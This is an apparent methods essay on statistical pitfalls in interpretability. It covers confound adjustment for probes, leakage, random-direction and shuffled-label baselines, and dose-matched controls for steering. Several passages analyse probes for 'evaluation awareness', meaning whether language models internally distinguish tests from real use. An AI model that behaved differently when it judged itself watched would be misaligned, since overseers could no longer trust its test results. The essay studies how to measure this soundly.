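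A simpler safeguard is to estimate the reliability, for instance by measuring the confound twice, and put it into the formula above. If the measurement errors are random, the result is the largest partial correlation that a probe reading only the confound could produce. If that maximum is 0.32, an observed value of 0.35 is little evidence that the probe reads anything else.

Controlling for the wrong variable causes the same problem. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) adjusted the scores of reward models and other automatic judges, using the same calculation that adjusts a probe's score. For each of 353 programming problems, they made a correct and a buggy solution, each with and without comments. Comments can't affect whether a program passes its tests, but adding them raised a reward model's score by 0.083 for correct code and 0.154 for buggy code.

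Adjusting for a set of surface features brought the comment effects to −0.041 and +0.035, neither distinguishable from zero. The advantage of correct over buggy code barely changed, from 0.158 to 0.160 for uncommented programs. But adjusting for length alone increased the comment effects to 0.62 and 0.68. The reward model scored programs higher when they had long explanatory comments and lower when they had a single bare comment line, so no single slope for length could correct both effects. The full adjustment worked only for the style of comment it was fitted on. Of the effects of three other styles, it overcorrected one, reduced another and increased the third.

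### Correctness or the model's own judgement

It is hard to tell whether a probe detects correct answers or answers the model judges to be correct, because a model usually judges its correct answers to be correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases in which the model's judgement did not match the answer's correctness. Four open models with up to 14 billion parameters answered maths questions and questions about which actor played a given role. For each question, Lu selected one correct and one wrong answer and asked the model, in a separate turn, whether it believed each one. Lu kept only pairs in which the model judged both answers confidently. The activations came from the last token of the answer, before the model saw the question about its belief.

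Every question contributes one answer to each class, so its topic and difficulty cancel in the difference-in-means, but the model's judgement does not. To test whether the direction follows correctness or the model's judgement, Lu used the cases where the two conflict, which are correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed.

The difference-in-means direction between correct and wrong answers, fitted on one subject and tested on the other, did worse than chance at identifying the correct answer when correctness conflicted with endorsement. In all eight combinations of model and subject, it ranked an endorsed wrong answer above a rejected correct one with a probability between 0.567 and 0.874, where chance is 0.5.

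Lu then gave endorsed and rejected answers equal weight in both classes, the method that recovered 2 e1 in the toy data. It did not help here. The AUROCs for correctness on the conflicts were between 0.167 and 0.441, while a direction built the same way for self-judgement predicted the model's judgement with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928.

The additive model explains how a balanced direction can fail. Let c be the shift in activations from wrong to correct, and j the shift from rejected to endorsed. Balancing gives the direction c, and on that direction a rejected correct answer outscores an endorsed wrong one by

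c·(c − j) = c·c − c·j

This is negative if j's component along c is longer than c itself. In the toy data, concept and topic are at right angles, so the problem doesn't arise. Balancing keeps j out of the direction, but the score still changes with j unless the researcher also projects j out.

Lu's regressions fit this account. Among answers to the same question, the balanced correctness score rose with correctness by 0.10 to 0.23 in standardised units when judgement was held fixed, and with judgement by 0.35 to 0.69. The direction would therefore pass a test for whether any information about correctness remains, but a user who relied on it when correctness and judgement conflicted would usually get the wrong answer.

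Both directions might also track the probability the model assigned to its own answer, or the answer's length. Lu therefore adjusted the scores at each layer for the number of tokens in the response and their average log-probability, then recalculated the AUROCs. Lu subtracted the correctness direction's AUROC for correctness from the self-judgement direction's AUROC for judgement. This gap ranged from 0.138 to 0.761 before the adjustment and from 0.180 to 0.751 afterwards, and it grew in six of the eight cases. It fell most, from 0.334 to 0.180, for OLMo-3-7B on maths, where log-probability alone predicted the model's judgement with an AUROC of 0.768.

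Probability and length, as Lu measured them, do not explain the gap. But the probability measure averages over every token of the response, including the reasoning in the maths answers, so it may poorly reflect the model's confidence in the final number. Part of the remaining gap could be due to confidence that the regression did not control for. The study also selected confident judgements on questions that a model sometimes gets wrong, so it does not show how often a correctness probe would fail in ordinary use.

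### Removing too much

A direction can fail a residual test because the adjustment removes variation that belongs to the concept. Statisticians call this over-control. Suppose a researcher adjusts the score of e1, the perfect direction, for topic. On the unbalanced toy data, the regression subtracts 0.6t from a score that never depended on topic, and the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.79. A researcher who didn't know that e1 was the perfect direction might conclude that it had depended on topic.

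The same adjustment looks like an improvement if the researcher checks only the minority cases, where topic points to the wrong class. The AUROC on those cases rises from 0.92 to 0.99 because the reversed tilt helps there. Weon and Kang found the same pattern in a simulation. A score that did not depend on the surface features rose from 0.903 to 0.987 on the cases that those features misclassify, but fell from 0.973 to 0.748 overall.

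Their results on real data are similar. One task was to pick the sentence that answers a question, and the surface features included the words shared by the sentence and the question. Adjusting a model's relevance scores raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.882 where the surface features gave the wrong answer, but lowered it from 0.932 to 0.836 overall. The overall AUROC fell in every such dataset where the difficult cases improved. Weon and Kang therefore recommend always reporting both numbers.

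A score can be strongly associated with a confound without depending on it. Weon and Kang tested three language models as judges of code and found that comments had no overall effect on their scores. They then selected programs so that comments appeared increasingly on the correct ones. The share of score variance that format could explain rose from zero to as much as 71%, although the judges and the programs were the same. When all the correct programs had comments and none of the incorrect ones did, adjusting for format reduced the judges' rate of preferring correct code by 27 to 33 percentage points.

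Removing the confound can also hurt when the score does contain it. In another simulation, the score was the sum of the concept, 1.2 times the confound, and noise. The adjustment raised the AUROC from 0.783 to 0.951 when the concept and confound were uncorrelated, but lowered it from 0.933 to 0.737 when their correlation was 0.8.

Correlations can't settle whether the shared variation belongs to the concept, because that is a causal question. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* illustrates this with diet. Sodium intake may confound the association between energy intake and blood pressure, or energy intake may affect blood pressure through sodium intake. The correlations and the statistical test are the same in both cases. Likewise, if a model has no representation of correctness apart from its confidence, adjusting for confidence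 will remove everything useful from a correctness probe. To justify the adjustment, a researcher needs cases where confidence and correctness disagree, or an outside reason to treat confidence as a nuisance.

### A shared direction that anger needed

Kuli (2026) ran into this problem in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* when steering Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Each emotion direction was a difference-in-means between emotional and neutral recordings. Steering toward sadness worked, but steering toward anger or surprise mostly made the voice sound happy. The directions for anger, happiness and surprise were nearly parallel. Their cosines with the main axis of the four emotion directions were between 0.89 and 0.94, while the cosine for sadness had an absolute value of only 0.245.

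To correct for this shared axis, Kuli projected out none, half, three-quarters or all of each direction's component along it, rescaled the result to the same length, and steered 240 sentences with each version. In the table, the first number is the average probability that a speech classifier gave to the intended emotion, and the second is the probability of the strongest rival emotion.

| Shared component kept | Angry | Happy | Sad | Surprised |
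|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.184 / 0.334 | 0.503 / 0.279 | 0.647 / 0.050 | 0.139 / 0.414 |
| 50% | 0.288 / 0.162 | 0.510 / 0.175 | 0.644 / 0.043 | 0.044 / 0.427 |
| 25% | 0.119 / 0.081 | 0.534 / 0.092 | 0.658 / 0.034 | 0.043 / 0.385 |
| 0% | 0.016 / 0.040 | 0.205 / 0.115 | 0.701 / 0.027 | 0.031 / 0.389 |

Happiness already outperformed the emotions it was compared with before any of the shared component was removed. Of the two that had done worse than happiness, only anger came to outperform it, and anger did best with half of the shared component still in place. Surprise got worse at every step of the removal. The results for sadness hardly changed, which suggests that altering and rescaling the vectors does no harm by itself.

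Removing the whole component also removed the anger, so the shared axis is not simply a confound. It may represent arousal, which anger, happiness and surprise share and which a voice needs to sound angry. Alternatively, the remainders may be mostly noise. At cosines of 0.89 to 0.94, a remainder has only 34% to 46% of the original length, so rescaling it magnifies any estimation error two to three times. When Kuli built directions from two separate groups of speakers, the two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, barely more than the 0.60 between anger and surprise, so little of what was specific to anger carried over to new voices.

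When Kuli removed the shared axis completely, the cosine between anger and happiness fell from +0.69 to −0.56. The angles between the remainders are not evidence of a clean separation, because vectors that have lost their main common axis must roughly cancel, as centred vectors do. At these cosines, the average cosine among the three emotions would be near −0.4 whatever the recordings contain.

The activations did contain the distinction that steering failed to produce. A probe tested on new speakers distinguished anger, happiness and surprise with 0.68 accuracy at layer 24, against 0.33 for guessing. A failed steering test on what remains of a direction after the confound is removed therefore does not prove that the model lacks a separate representation.

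### When the removal step leaks the confound

Adjusting for a confound can also add information about it to data that had none. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *Confound-leakage*.

Take a feature x that is 0 or 1 at random and has nothing to do with topic or label. In a finite sample, a regression of x on topic will still find a small slope, say 0.05. Subtracting the prediction, 0.5 + 0.05t, leaves four possible values:

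| | t = +1 | t = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | −0.55 | −0.45 |
| x = 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Anyone who sees the adjusted value now knows the topic. A linear classifier can't use this, because the regression has made the covariance with topic zero, but a decision tree or a neural network can by learning the four values. In the toy data, where topic matches the label 80% of the time, either model would predict the label with 80% accuracy from a feature that began as noise.

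The leak can show up in AUROC even without a classifier. Many examples had the same score before the adjustment, and the subtraction breaks those ties by topic, so the adjusted feature has an AUROC of 0.35 instead of 0.5. It would have been 0.65 if the chance slope had been negative. Scores that take few distinct values are most at risk, including probabilities from a probe that is nearly always close to 0 or 1. The raw dot product h·v is safer to adjust.

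*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes a probable case of leakage caused by confound removal. The study predicted results on the Trail Making Test, a timed test of attention. Removing the effects of sex, age and education was expected to make the predictions worse, but it made them slightly better. Citing Hamdan and colleagues, the paper attributes the gain to leakage, which is most likely when the confounds correlate strongly with the target and there are many features.

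Removing a confound can legitimately improve prediction by taking out a noisy component, so an improvement doesn't prove leakage. In the toy data, projecting out topic raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.92. Weon and Kang tested for leakage directly on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They adjusted a classifier's probabilities for surface features, then tried to recover what those features alone would predict. The adjustment was meant to hide this surface signal, but a nonlinear probe's success at recovering it rose from 0.581 before the adjustment to 0.827 after it.

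Rerunning the whole procedure on shuffled activations distinguishes between the two explanations. The researcher randomly reassigns the activations among the examples and leaves the confounds and labels unchanged. The shuffled activations contain no information about the labels, so any consistent departure from chance on held-out examples must come from the removal step.

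## Random directions as a baseline for probe scores

A random direction, drawn without using the labels, often has an AUROC well away from 0.5 because two classes of text usually differ in many ways. A concept direction should therefore score higher than random directions, and the result of this comparison depends on how the researcher draws them.

### Why an arbitrary direction separates two classes

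Take two classes whose mean activations differ by δ, with covariance Σ within each class. Along a direction u of length 1, the class means are δ·u apart, and the scores within a class have the variance uᵀΣu. The separation in standard deviations is

d′ = (δ·u) / √(uᵀΣu)

If the scores are normally distributed with the same variance in both classes, the difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is also normal, with mean δ·u and twice the variance. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

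AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Now let every direction u be equally likely. In d dimensions the squared entries of u sum to 1, so each averages 1/d. The squared gap then averages |δ|²/d and the variance averages tr(Σ)/d, where the trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances along all axes. The number of dimensions cancels:

E[d′²] ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ)

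For the toy data with noise of variance 1 in each of 1,000 dimensions, |δ|² is 2² + 2.4² = 9.76. The trace is 1,002.56, of which 1,000 comes from the noise and 2.56 from topic varying within each class. A typical random direction therefore has a d′ of 0.099 and an AUROC of 0.53, or 0.47 if it points the other way.

Random directions score higher when the classes are further apart, even if something other than the concept separates them. Suppose the positive examples also had a different prompt format, which moved their activations by 10 along some other axis. Then |δ|² would be 109.76, and a typical random direction would score 0.59.

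Noël, who gives this derivation, found gaps of about that size in real activations. On the evaluation-awareness data, the formula predicted an average AUROC of 0.570 for random directions at a single layer, and the observed average was 0.599. The formula gives only the rough size, since |δ|²/tr(Σ) varied by a factor of 8.2 between models while the observed averages all fell between 0.593 and 0.605.

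Results are similar on the Utility dataset, where the task is to pick the more pleasant of two described situations. In the later layers of Llama-2-7b-chat, random directions are right about 60% of the time, compared with about 83% for logistic regression and 78% for the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate". A direction with 65% accuracy would look clearly better than chance, but it would be only about five points more accurate than a random direction.

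The 60% figure depends on orienting each random direction toward the more pleasant situation. Without that step, the average AUROC over all directions would be exactly 0.5 on any dataset, even one that most directions separate well. This is because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.6 into 0.4.

This limits what the random control in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) can show. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that announced either a real user or an AI evaluator. In six open models, it separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Random directions averaged about 0.5 at every layer, and they took this as confirmation that the separation was specific to their direction. But the average had to be near 0.5, so the informative result is the spread around it, which they report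 as narrow. A fair comparison would also score each random direction at its own best layer.

### Cosines and effective dimension

The same problem affects comparisons between directions. The cosine between two uniformly random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is the chance level. In 4,096 dimensions this is 0.016, so a cosine of 0.3 between two concept vectors is 19 standard deviations from zero.

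Concept vectors are not uniformly random, though. They come from activations, which vary much more along some axes than along others, so two unrelated vectors may both point largely along the same few axes. If two random vectors a and b have the covariance S, the square of a·b averages tr(S²), and the product of their squared lengths averages (tr S)². The mean squared cosine is then about 1/D, where

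D = (tr S)² / tr(S²)

is the effective dimension. It equals d when all axes have the same variance and is smaller otherwise. In 4,096 dimensions, a single axis with 14% of the total variance is enough to reduce it to about 51.

With 50 effective dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.14, so a cosine of 0.3 is only about 2 standard deviations from zero. The cosine of 0.12 that Galeone and colleagues found between a detection direction and the refusal direction would be within one standard deviation of zero.

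When one or two axes account for most of the variance, a normal curve can understate how often large cosines occur. It is safer to draw a few thousand random vectors with the right covariance and count how many have a cosine at least as large as the observed one.

### What different random directions hold fixed

Each method of drawing random directions keeps some properties of the concept direction and randomises the rest. The table lists four methods, from the loosest comparison to the strictest.

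| Random directions | How to draw them | What a higher score for the real direction suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Draw d independent normal numbers and rescale to length 1 | It is better than an arbitrary axis |
| Covariance-matched | Draw from a normal distribution with the activations' covariance | It is better than an arbitrary axis along which activations vary |
| Shuffled labels | Shuffle the training labels and repeat the recipe | The labels contributed something |
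| Shuffled within clusters | Shuffle labels only among examples with the same topic or format | The labels contributed something beyond the cluster |

One can generate a covariance-matched direction without a large matrix calculation by subtracting the mean from every activation, multiplying each result by an independent normal random number, and adding up the products. Shuffling the labels before taking a difference-in-means does nearly the same thing, with weights of +1/n and −1/n instead of normal random numbers. The two middle rows of the table are therefore almost the same test for a difference-in-means, but they can differ a lot for a trained classifier.

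On the toy data in 1,000 dimensions, a typical isotropic direction scores 0.53 and a typical covariance-matched direction scores 0.56. Concept and topic both add variance, so covariance-matched directions tend to align with them and score higher. The contaminated difference-in-means direction scores 0.90, well above both.

Shuffling labels within topics gives a much harder comparison. It leaves 80% of the positive labels in one topic, so with many examples the null direction becomes 0.72 e1 + 2.4 e2 and scores 0.85 on the real labels. The real labels therefore add only 0.05 to the score from the topic mixture alone.

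*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of restricted shuffle. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run recovers the right answer. Early states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled-label control, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B. Position can't explain that advantage, but other differences among states at the same position could.

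### Control tasks for trained probes

A trained classifier can separate examples that no fixed direction would separate by luck, even when there are more examples than dimensions. Given n = 2(d + 1) examples in d dimensions with no special alignment, a linear classifier can separate half of all possible labellings. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, that is 4,610 examples.

Testing on held-out examples usually reveals this kind of memorisation, but not if the same items recur in training and test data, as words constantly do. A probe for parts of speech could memorise that "dog" is a noun and "run" is a verb, then score well on new sentences without using any information the model encodes about grammar.

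Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much memorisation contributes to a probe's accuracy. They gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The tags have no grammatical meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

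On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified the real part of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random tag with 71.2%. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the network, although they were almost equally accurate on the real task. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

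High control accuracy doesn't prove that the probe did the memorising, because the activations may make word identity easy to read. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) presents the labelling task to the model as a prompt. This method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questioned whether control accuracy can be attributed to the probe alone.

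Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) combine control tasks with an isotropic baseline in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. On average, a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains k/d of the squared length of any fixed set of vectors. During the training of two small models, they measured how far the share of next-token loss gradients inside a concept's subspace exceeded k/d. The share inside a subspace fitted to random word labels can also exceed k/d, so they subtracted that excess. In the larger model, the difference was positive in only 59% of measurements over the first 32 training steps, and in 90% from step 64 onward.

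A difference-in-means direction has little capacity to memorise individual words, so selectivity matters less for it. The more relevant control is to recompute the direction with shuffled labels.

### P-values and the choice of layer

To get a p-value, draw B random directions, run each through the same procedure as the real one, and count how many score at least as high:

p = (1 + number of random scores ≥ the real score) / (B + 1)

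The 1 in the numerator counts the real direction. If the real direction were another random draw, each of the B + 1 positions in the ranking would be equally likely, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is also the smallest p-value the test can give. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries, notes that 20 draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05 and that 100 draws allow a minimum of 0.0099.

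A researcher who tests many layers needs more random draws. With 21 layers, the Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 21, the next by 20, and so on. To be significant at the 0.05 level, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/21, or about 0.0024, which takes at least 419 draws.

If a researcher reports only the best layer for a concept direction, each random direction should also be scored at its best layer. In the toy setting, taking the best of 30 independent layers raises a typical random score from 0.53 to 0.56. On data where random directions average 0.60 at a single layer, the best of 30 would typically reach 0.77. Likewise, if the researcher would have reversed a concept direction with an AUROC of 0.3 and reported 0.7, a random direction that scores 0.3 should also count as 0.7.

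Layers are not independent, however, because concept directions and activations change gradually from one layer to the next. Drawing a fresh random direction at every layer therefore gives the baseline too many independent chances to score high, which makes the threshold too strict. Noël drew isotropic directions with the same correlation between neighbouring layers as the real ones, 0.89, but their correlation still fell too quickly between more distant layers. Shuffling the labels once and using the same shuffle at every layer avoids the problem, because the resulting directions inherit the correlations in the activations. Noël therefore treats the shuffled-label result as the main one.

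In another analysis, Heidari and colleagues did select the best layer for their random directions. They tested whether prompts that score as evaluation-like are also the ones where the model says it is being tested. For each model, they compared the concept direction's strongest rank correlation at any layer with the strongest from ten random directions per layer. The concept direction did worse in four of the six models. It did better in Qwen3-32B, with 0.188 against 0.134, and in Olmo3-7B, with 0.159 against 0.124. Beating ten random draws gives a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09, so even these two results are weak evidence.

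### High scores that random directions can match

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Some fact-checking systems ask a language model to split a text into separate claims before checking each one. Yen gave Qwen2.5-7B biographies in which one year was wrong and told it to correct any mistakes. The model sometimes copied the wrong year and sometimes replaced it with the right one from memory.

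To test whether these replacements involve the same internal signal as ordinary conflicts between a text and the model's memory, Yen trained a probe on question-answering examples with such conflicts, then applied it unchanged to the claims. The probe distinguished claims that contradicted the biography from faithful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.94. In a more closely matched comparison, between 108 claims containing the original year and 62 containing the altered one, the AUROC reached 0.98. Both maxima occurred at layer 28, the last.

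Shuffling the claims' labels gave a p-value of 0.0005 for both results, the smallest possible with 2,000 shuffles, even after allowing for the choice of layer. But that test keeps the direction fixed, so it shows only that that direction's scores are related to the labels. Many arbitrary directions would also pass. On the matched comparison at layer 28, 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91.

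Before any correction, the probe beat the 95% range for random directions at only two of the 21 layers in the first comparison, 18 and 28, and only at layer 28 in the matched one. After the Holm correction, layer 18 dropped out. Whether layer 28 remained depended on how Yen drew the random directions, as these adjusted p-values show:

| Random directions at layer 28 | Contradictory vs faithful claims | Original vs altered year |
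|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Covariance of the training activations | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Covariance of the claims' activations | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Random directions that follow the claims' own covariance are the hardest baseline to beat because they tend to point along axes on which these particular claims differ. Yen also trained 100 probes on shuffled labels, but that comparison could not have reached significance, because the smallest p-value possible with 100 probes is about 0.01, which becomes 0.21 after correction for 21 layers.

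A probe trained directly on the claims reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00 at every layer. It scored 1.00 even when the task was only to tell which of two versions of the biographies a faithful claim came from. The claims are so easy to separate that a high AUROC is weak evidence of which property a direction tracks. Yen had required in advance that the conflict probe beat the random directions in at least half of the layers, and it fell far short. Layer 28 may contain a real signal, but Yen did not test whether the probe was detecting the model's next-word prediction there instead of a conflict.

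### One recipe, 36 prompts

A direction can score higher than every random baseline and still depend on an arbitrary choice in how it was built. Researchers who study evaluation awareness usually write one prompt that announces a test and one that describes ordinary use, then take the difference-in-means. Noël asked how much the resulting direction depends on the wording of the prompts.

He wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, then paired each evaluation framing with each deployment framing around identical task text, which gave 36 pairs. He then scored each direction on 400 prompts, a mixture of multiple-choice test questions and real user requests. As in earlier studies, the score was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, so a score of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3.

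The table shows the scores of three directions for four sizes of Qwen2.5. All three directions use the same evaluation framing, a trial monitored by an oversight team, and differ only in the deployment framing. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
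| Request through an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

One could conclude from the same models that evaluation awareness grows with model size, shrinks or does neither. Across all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. In published studies, Chaudhary and colleagues had reported a positive trend and Manek a negative one, and both results fell within this range.

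Correlations based on four models are unstable, so noise could produce such a range. Noël tested this by splitting the 400 prompts into halves and computing each trend on each half. The results agreed closely, with an estimated reliability of 0.874 for the full set, so the wording itself changes the trend. Positive and negative trends also both appeared in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2.

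The directions also changed with the wording. Two directions built from the same pair of framings on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different framings had an average cosine similarity of 0.37.

### How much of the score belongs to the model

Noël then divided the variance of the scores among its sources. Differences between the four models accounted for 0.8%. The largest source was processing choices that published descriptions don't specify, such as whether to truncate prompts and which tokens to average over. These choices accounted for 27.5% when he included 12 versions of them in the analysis.

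For comparing models, the most damaging source is the interaction between model and wording, because it means that different prompts rank the models differently. The reliability of a comparison that uses k prompt pairs and n blocks of test items is

reliability = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn))

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘw the interaction of model and wording, σ²ₘᵢ the interaction of model and test items, and σ²ᵣ the remainder. With one prompt pair and one block of items, the reliability was 0.018, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, because more items don't reduce the σ²ₘw term, while unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541.

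Both figures fall below 0.80, a common standard. If the models differed as much as published scores suggest, about nine prompt pairs would be enough to reach it. These estimates come from only four models, and single-prompt reliability in the other families went as high as 0.263. Noël also chose the framings himself, so a different set could change the share attributed to wording.

Class imbalance can also affect how probe scores appear to change with model size. The noise variance of a difference-in-means is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the class sizes, so most of it comes from the smaller class. Splitting 204 examples into 10 and 194 instead of equally makes the variance more than five times as large. Noël argues that this noise grows relative to the concept in larger models and lowers their scores.

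When he varied the class imbalance, the correlation with size was +0.80 for equal classes and between −0.20 and +0.13 when the smaller class made up 5% to 30% of the examples. These results fit his explanation, but the correlation was +0.87 when the smaller class was empty, which the explanation does not predict. He presents imbalance as a risk to check for and does not attribute any published trend to it.

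### Scores from a direction without content

A classifier that only counts words separates the two classes in the 400 test prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" for the test questions and "write" for the user requests. Any direction that reflects format or source will therefore score well.

Noël measured this effect with Manek's released prompts, which consist of 204 questions, each in two versions with different answer letters. The published direction is the average difference between the versions. Noël randomly chose whether to reverse the sign of each difference before averaging. This keeps the questions, activations and method the same, but removes the consistent contrast that was supposed to give the direction its meaning.

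These random directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The eight comparisons cover four models and two prompt formats, because Manek's code contained both formats and did not record which one had produced the published numbers. The result depended on the format. The published score for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 0.211, was 2.07 standard deviations above the random directions in one format and 0.18 above them in the other. No model's score was more than two standard deviations above the random directions in both formats.

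Random signs are a poor control when all pairs shift the activations in nearly the same way. If every difference were the same vector, any choice of signs would give a multiple of that vector, and after rescaling the random direction would be the real one or its opposite. Noël's own prompts come close to this, since a single pair gives a direction with a cosine of 0.9925 with the full average. Flipping signs on such pairs would produce directions with a typical cosine of about 0.98 with the real one, so failing to beat them would be uninformative. The control is more informative for Manek's questions, which vary more and had a corresponding cosine of only 0.138.

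The result leaves open whether models represent being evaluated, because these prompts can't distinguish such a representation from a difference in format. The positive trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported across 15 models held up when Noël subtracted the part of each score due to choosing the best layer. The correlation fell only from +0.600 to +0.561. He could not repeat the sign-flip control on those models, because it requires the original prompts and new runs of every model.

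### Networks with random weights

All the baselines so far use activations from a trained model. To test whether the model has learned to compute a concept, we should compare it with an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing the whole procedure on copies of the network with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain responses because they had not corrected for testing many locations.

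The paper trained linear probes on BERT's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat this baseline. The other layers still contain the information, since much of it is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing the trained model with random networks shows how much training adds to what a probe can already get from the text.

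A third test predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and randomising the layers above them reduced this to 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones, though the paper describes the gain in the trained layers as slight. When a baseline varies very little, even a small improvement can be many standard deviations, so a report should give the size of the improvement as well as its significance.

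The paper also suggests a null that takes less compute, which is to apply a random rotation to the activations. For a direction fixed in advance, this is the isotropic test, because rotating the activations has the same effect on the scores as rotating the direction the other way. The rotation tests nothing if the probe is retrained afterwards, because a difference-in-means or standard logistic regression probe rotates with the data and gets exactly the same score as before.

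Even with a well-chosen null, several incompatible explanations can fit the same activations equally well, and all can beat a random baseline. The paper considers this the deepest problem. For example, comparison with random directions could not have shown which of Galeone and colleagues' two detection directions the model uses, if either.

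## Random vectors and subspaces as a baseline for steering and ablation

Adding a vector to the residual stream changes the input to every later layer, so a large enough vector in any direction changes what the model writes. The change can resemble the intended one. Suppose a model gives the flattering answer to 90% of two-choice questions. A vector that damaged the model until it chose at random would lower that share to 50%, and a researcher trying to reduce flattery might count this as a success.

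The size of this generic effect depends on the behaviour. Galeone and colleagues' random directions had no effect on Gemma's use of code fences, while Sadeghi and Becker's produced up to 30% of the rise in abstentions. Random vectors can show how much of an effect is generic if they perturb the model as strongly as the real vector does.

### Three ways to match the dose

Researchers usually give the random vectors the same length as the concept vector. But a model is far more sensitive to some directions than to others, so two vectors of equal length can affect it by very different amounts.

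In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) instead adjust the strength of each vector so that all the vectors change the model's output on neutral prompts by the same amount. They measure this change with the KL divergence between the original and steered next-token probabilities, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more.

A small-perturbation formula shows how this differs from matching length. Let c be the steering strength, v the vector, and κ the KL divergence on neutral prompts. Without steering κ is zero, and it can't be negative, so c = 0 is a minimum and the first term that matters is quadratic:

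κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in the activations. A behaviour score s, such as the model's preference for one answer over another, changes in proportion to c:

Δs ≈ c (v·g)

where g is the gradient of s, the direction in activation space that raises the score fastest. Solving the first equation for c and substituting it into the second gives

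Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v·g) / √(vᵀFv)

The length of v cancels, so at a fixed κ the effect depends only on how much v changes the behaviour relative to how much it changes the output overall.

Suppose a concept vector and a random vector both have length 1. The concept vector has v·g = 1 and vᵀFv = 0.2, and the random vector has v·g = 0.1 and vᵀFv = 0.002. At strength 1, the concept vector changes the score by 1 and the random vector changes it by 0.1, so the concept vector looks ten times as effective. But the concept vector also produces a KL divergence of 0.1, compared with 0.001 for the random vector. At strength 10, the random vector matches the concept vector's KL divergence of 0.1 and also changes the score by 1, so the concept vector has no advantage when the KL divergences are equal.

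The result of KL matching depends on which neutral prompts the researcher uses and how many tokens the comparison covers. The formula also holds only for small pushes. In Luo and colleagues' tests, κ grew with the square of the strength, but the behavioural effect did not stay proportional to √κ. A comparison at one dose may therefore not hold at another.

Ablation has no strength to adjust, so its random baselines must be matched differently from those for steering. Projecting out a unit vector v moves an activation h by h·v, so the size of the edit depends on the activations. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) therefore compared each ablated direction with random directions along which the activations had a similar variance. Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 closest in variance to the probe's direction, aiming for a difference of at most 20%. Removing these directions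 reduced the model's accuracy above chance by at most 0.4% in any of 32 settings.

The variance match was probably loose in some of those settings. Most probe directions had tens of times the variance of a typical random direction, which few if any of 10,000 uniform draws would reach, and Jiang widened the 20% band when fewer than 200 draws fell within it. Drawing candidates with the activations' covariance would give closer matches. Matching variance also doesn't account for the shared offset. In the toy data, e3 has a variance of 1, but projecting it out moves every activation by about 10. Replacing each activation's component along v with the mean component, instead of zero, avoids this shift.

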